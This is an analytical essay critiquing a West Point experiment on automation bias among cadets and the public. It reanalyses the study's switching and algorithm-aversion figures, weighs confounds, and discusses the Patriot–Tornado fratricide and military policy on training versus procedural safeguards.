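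The paper's text gives lower switching rates (11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets) than its tables. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the text and tables probably use different denominators. In the text, the public's rates are 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice. These add up to 23.2%, almost exactly the rate in the table, as they would if each were a share of all rounds with advice rather than only those with that kind of adviser. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6%, which is close to the table's 14% but not as good a match. The table's figures are the ones to use for how often people changed their minds.

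The results on algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds (229 of 516 for the cadets), and conclude that West Point's training had not made cadets more willing to accept good advice. But a cadet can reject correct advice only if his first answer was wrong. The 516 rounds seem to be all the easier ones with AI advice, since 236 cadets played five each and got AI advice in 44% of them, or about 519. Even if the cadets had only guessed, they would have been wrong in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the advice would have been right in about half of those, or 129, compared with the 229 reported.

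Many of the 229 must therefore have been cadets who were already right, heard the adviser agree and kept their answer, which isn't aversion. The experiment may contain good evidence on whether cadets reject sound advice, but this figure doesn't provide it.

### Whether military education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The simplest alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who did well in practice changed their answers less. A person who is right 77% of the time should ignore advice that is right half the time, whatever they know about AI.

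The estimates in the table adjust for each person's practice score, and the gap remains. But that score comes from only five rounds, so it is a rough measure of skill. A cadet whose true accuracy was 77% would get all five right about 27% of the time, and three or fewer about a third of the time. Adjusting for the score therefore removes only part of the difference in skill.

The cadets' greater skill also narrows the measured gap, because wrong advice can mislead people only when their first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, and half the advice was wrong, the public abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the times that the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about 10%. These figures are rough, because time pressure probably lowered accuracy. The real gap in behaviour appears to have been larger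 than the one in the table, but its cause can't be determined from these figures.

A difference in effort is another possible cause. The public's practice score was close to what guessing would produce, and some survey takers may click through without looking carefully. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course and earned a little course credit. Only 45% of those invited completed the test, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

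The two groups were also tested three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because the pictures hadn't changed and most people's knowledge of AI was still basic. This is plausible for skill at recognising a wing, but less so for trust in an algorithm. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets were from the U.S. academy. If a background in AI protected the cadets, it should also predict who followed wrong advice, but it did not in the adjusted analysis.

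A better test would randomly assign half the cadets in one year group to a lesson on how automated advice fails, then have all of them identify the aircraft. In Skitka's similar experiment with students, such teaching reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The West Point test couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

The task also covered only part of an air-defence crew's work. Each picture had a correct answer, which participants in the easier rounds could find by comparing three features with a guide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to identify a track too, but they also had to decide whether to risk waiting. The test included no decision like that one, which has no guide and puts the person making it in danger.

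There is even less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. Such surveys measure attitudes, and an officer who favours close oversight may still accept a wrong symbol late at night. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want others to repeat it with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

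### What governments have promised and changed

Most official commitments emphasise training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. In May 2025 a United Nations group on autonomous weapons went slightly further in a provisional text, which would have states "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias as far as possible. Neither provision specifies how to measure the bias or how much is acceptable.

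Some countries have begun to act on this. In its 2020 education strategy, the Pentagon divides its personnel into six groups by what they need to know, from those who lead AI projects to those who only use the finished tools. Japan's defence ministry adopted its first basic policy on AI in 2024, in which it warns of errors and bias and requires human involvement. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. These measures might well help, but no published trial shows that any of them has reduced errors in a headquarters or a missile battery.

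After the Tornado's loss, the British concentrated on equipment and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. The board wanted air-route planners to work more closely with those who ran operations. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. The U.S. Army was reportedly speeding up work on a new system for identifying friendly forces.

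An invented example shows why changes like these could matter more than training. Suppose that 2,000 friendly flights pass a battery, one transponder in 100 fails, and one in ten of the silent aircraft matches the criteria for a hostile missile. The battery will then see two false alarms, and a crew that always trusts the screen will fire at both aircraft. Three remedies are available:

- training that lets crews catch half of the false alarms reduces the expected number of shootings from two to one;
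- a check after take-off that finds 80% of failed transponders reduces it to 0.4;
- criteria that match only one silent aircraft in 50 also reduce it to 0.4.

With all three remedies, the expected number falls to 0.04, or one shooting in 50,000 flights. With the last remedy, however, tighter criteria could exclude a real missile, and crews who pause to check for false alarms could pause too long.

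The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but in Kuwait one late shipment of communications equipment may have weakened two of them. Without the equipment, the crew lacked a wider picture, and the board thought its absence might also have made it harder for them to get the unencrypted transponder codes. To know how safe its crews are, a force has to look for such links as well as test each safeguard separately.

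According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board wrote that the problem behind the Patriot shootings was "not exactly a surprise", and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

CSET's study recommends that forces set qualification standards for users and regularly review the policies that govern automated systems. To find out whether individual training or the rules matter more, researchers could test serving air-defence crews in a simulator that shows friendly aircraft with dead transponders among incoming missiles. Half the crews would first take a course on false alarms. Half of each group would then work under a rule to fire as soon as the criteria are met, and the rest under a rule to contact headquarters first whenever time allows. If the course reduced mistaken firings on friendly aircraft only among crews told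 to contact headquarters first, an army would know to change its rules as well as train its crews.
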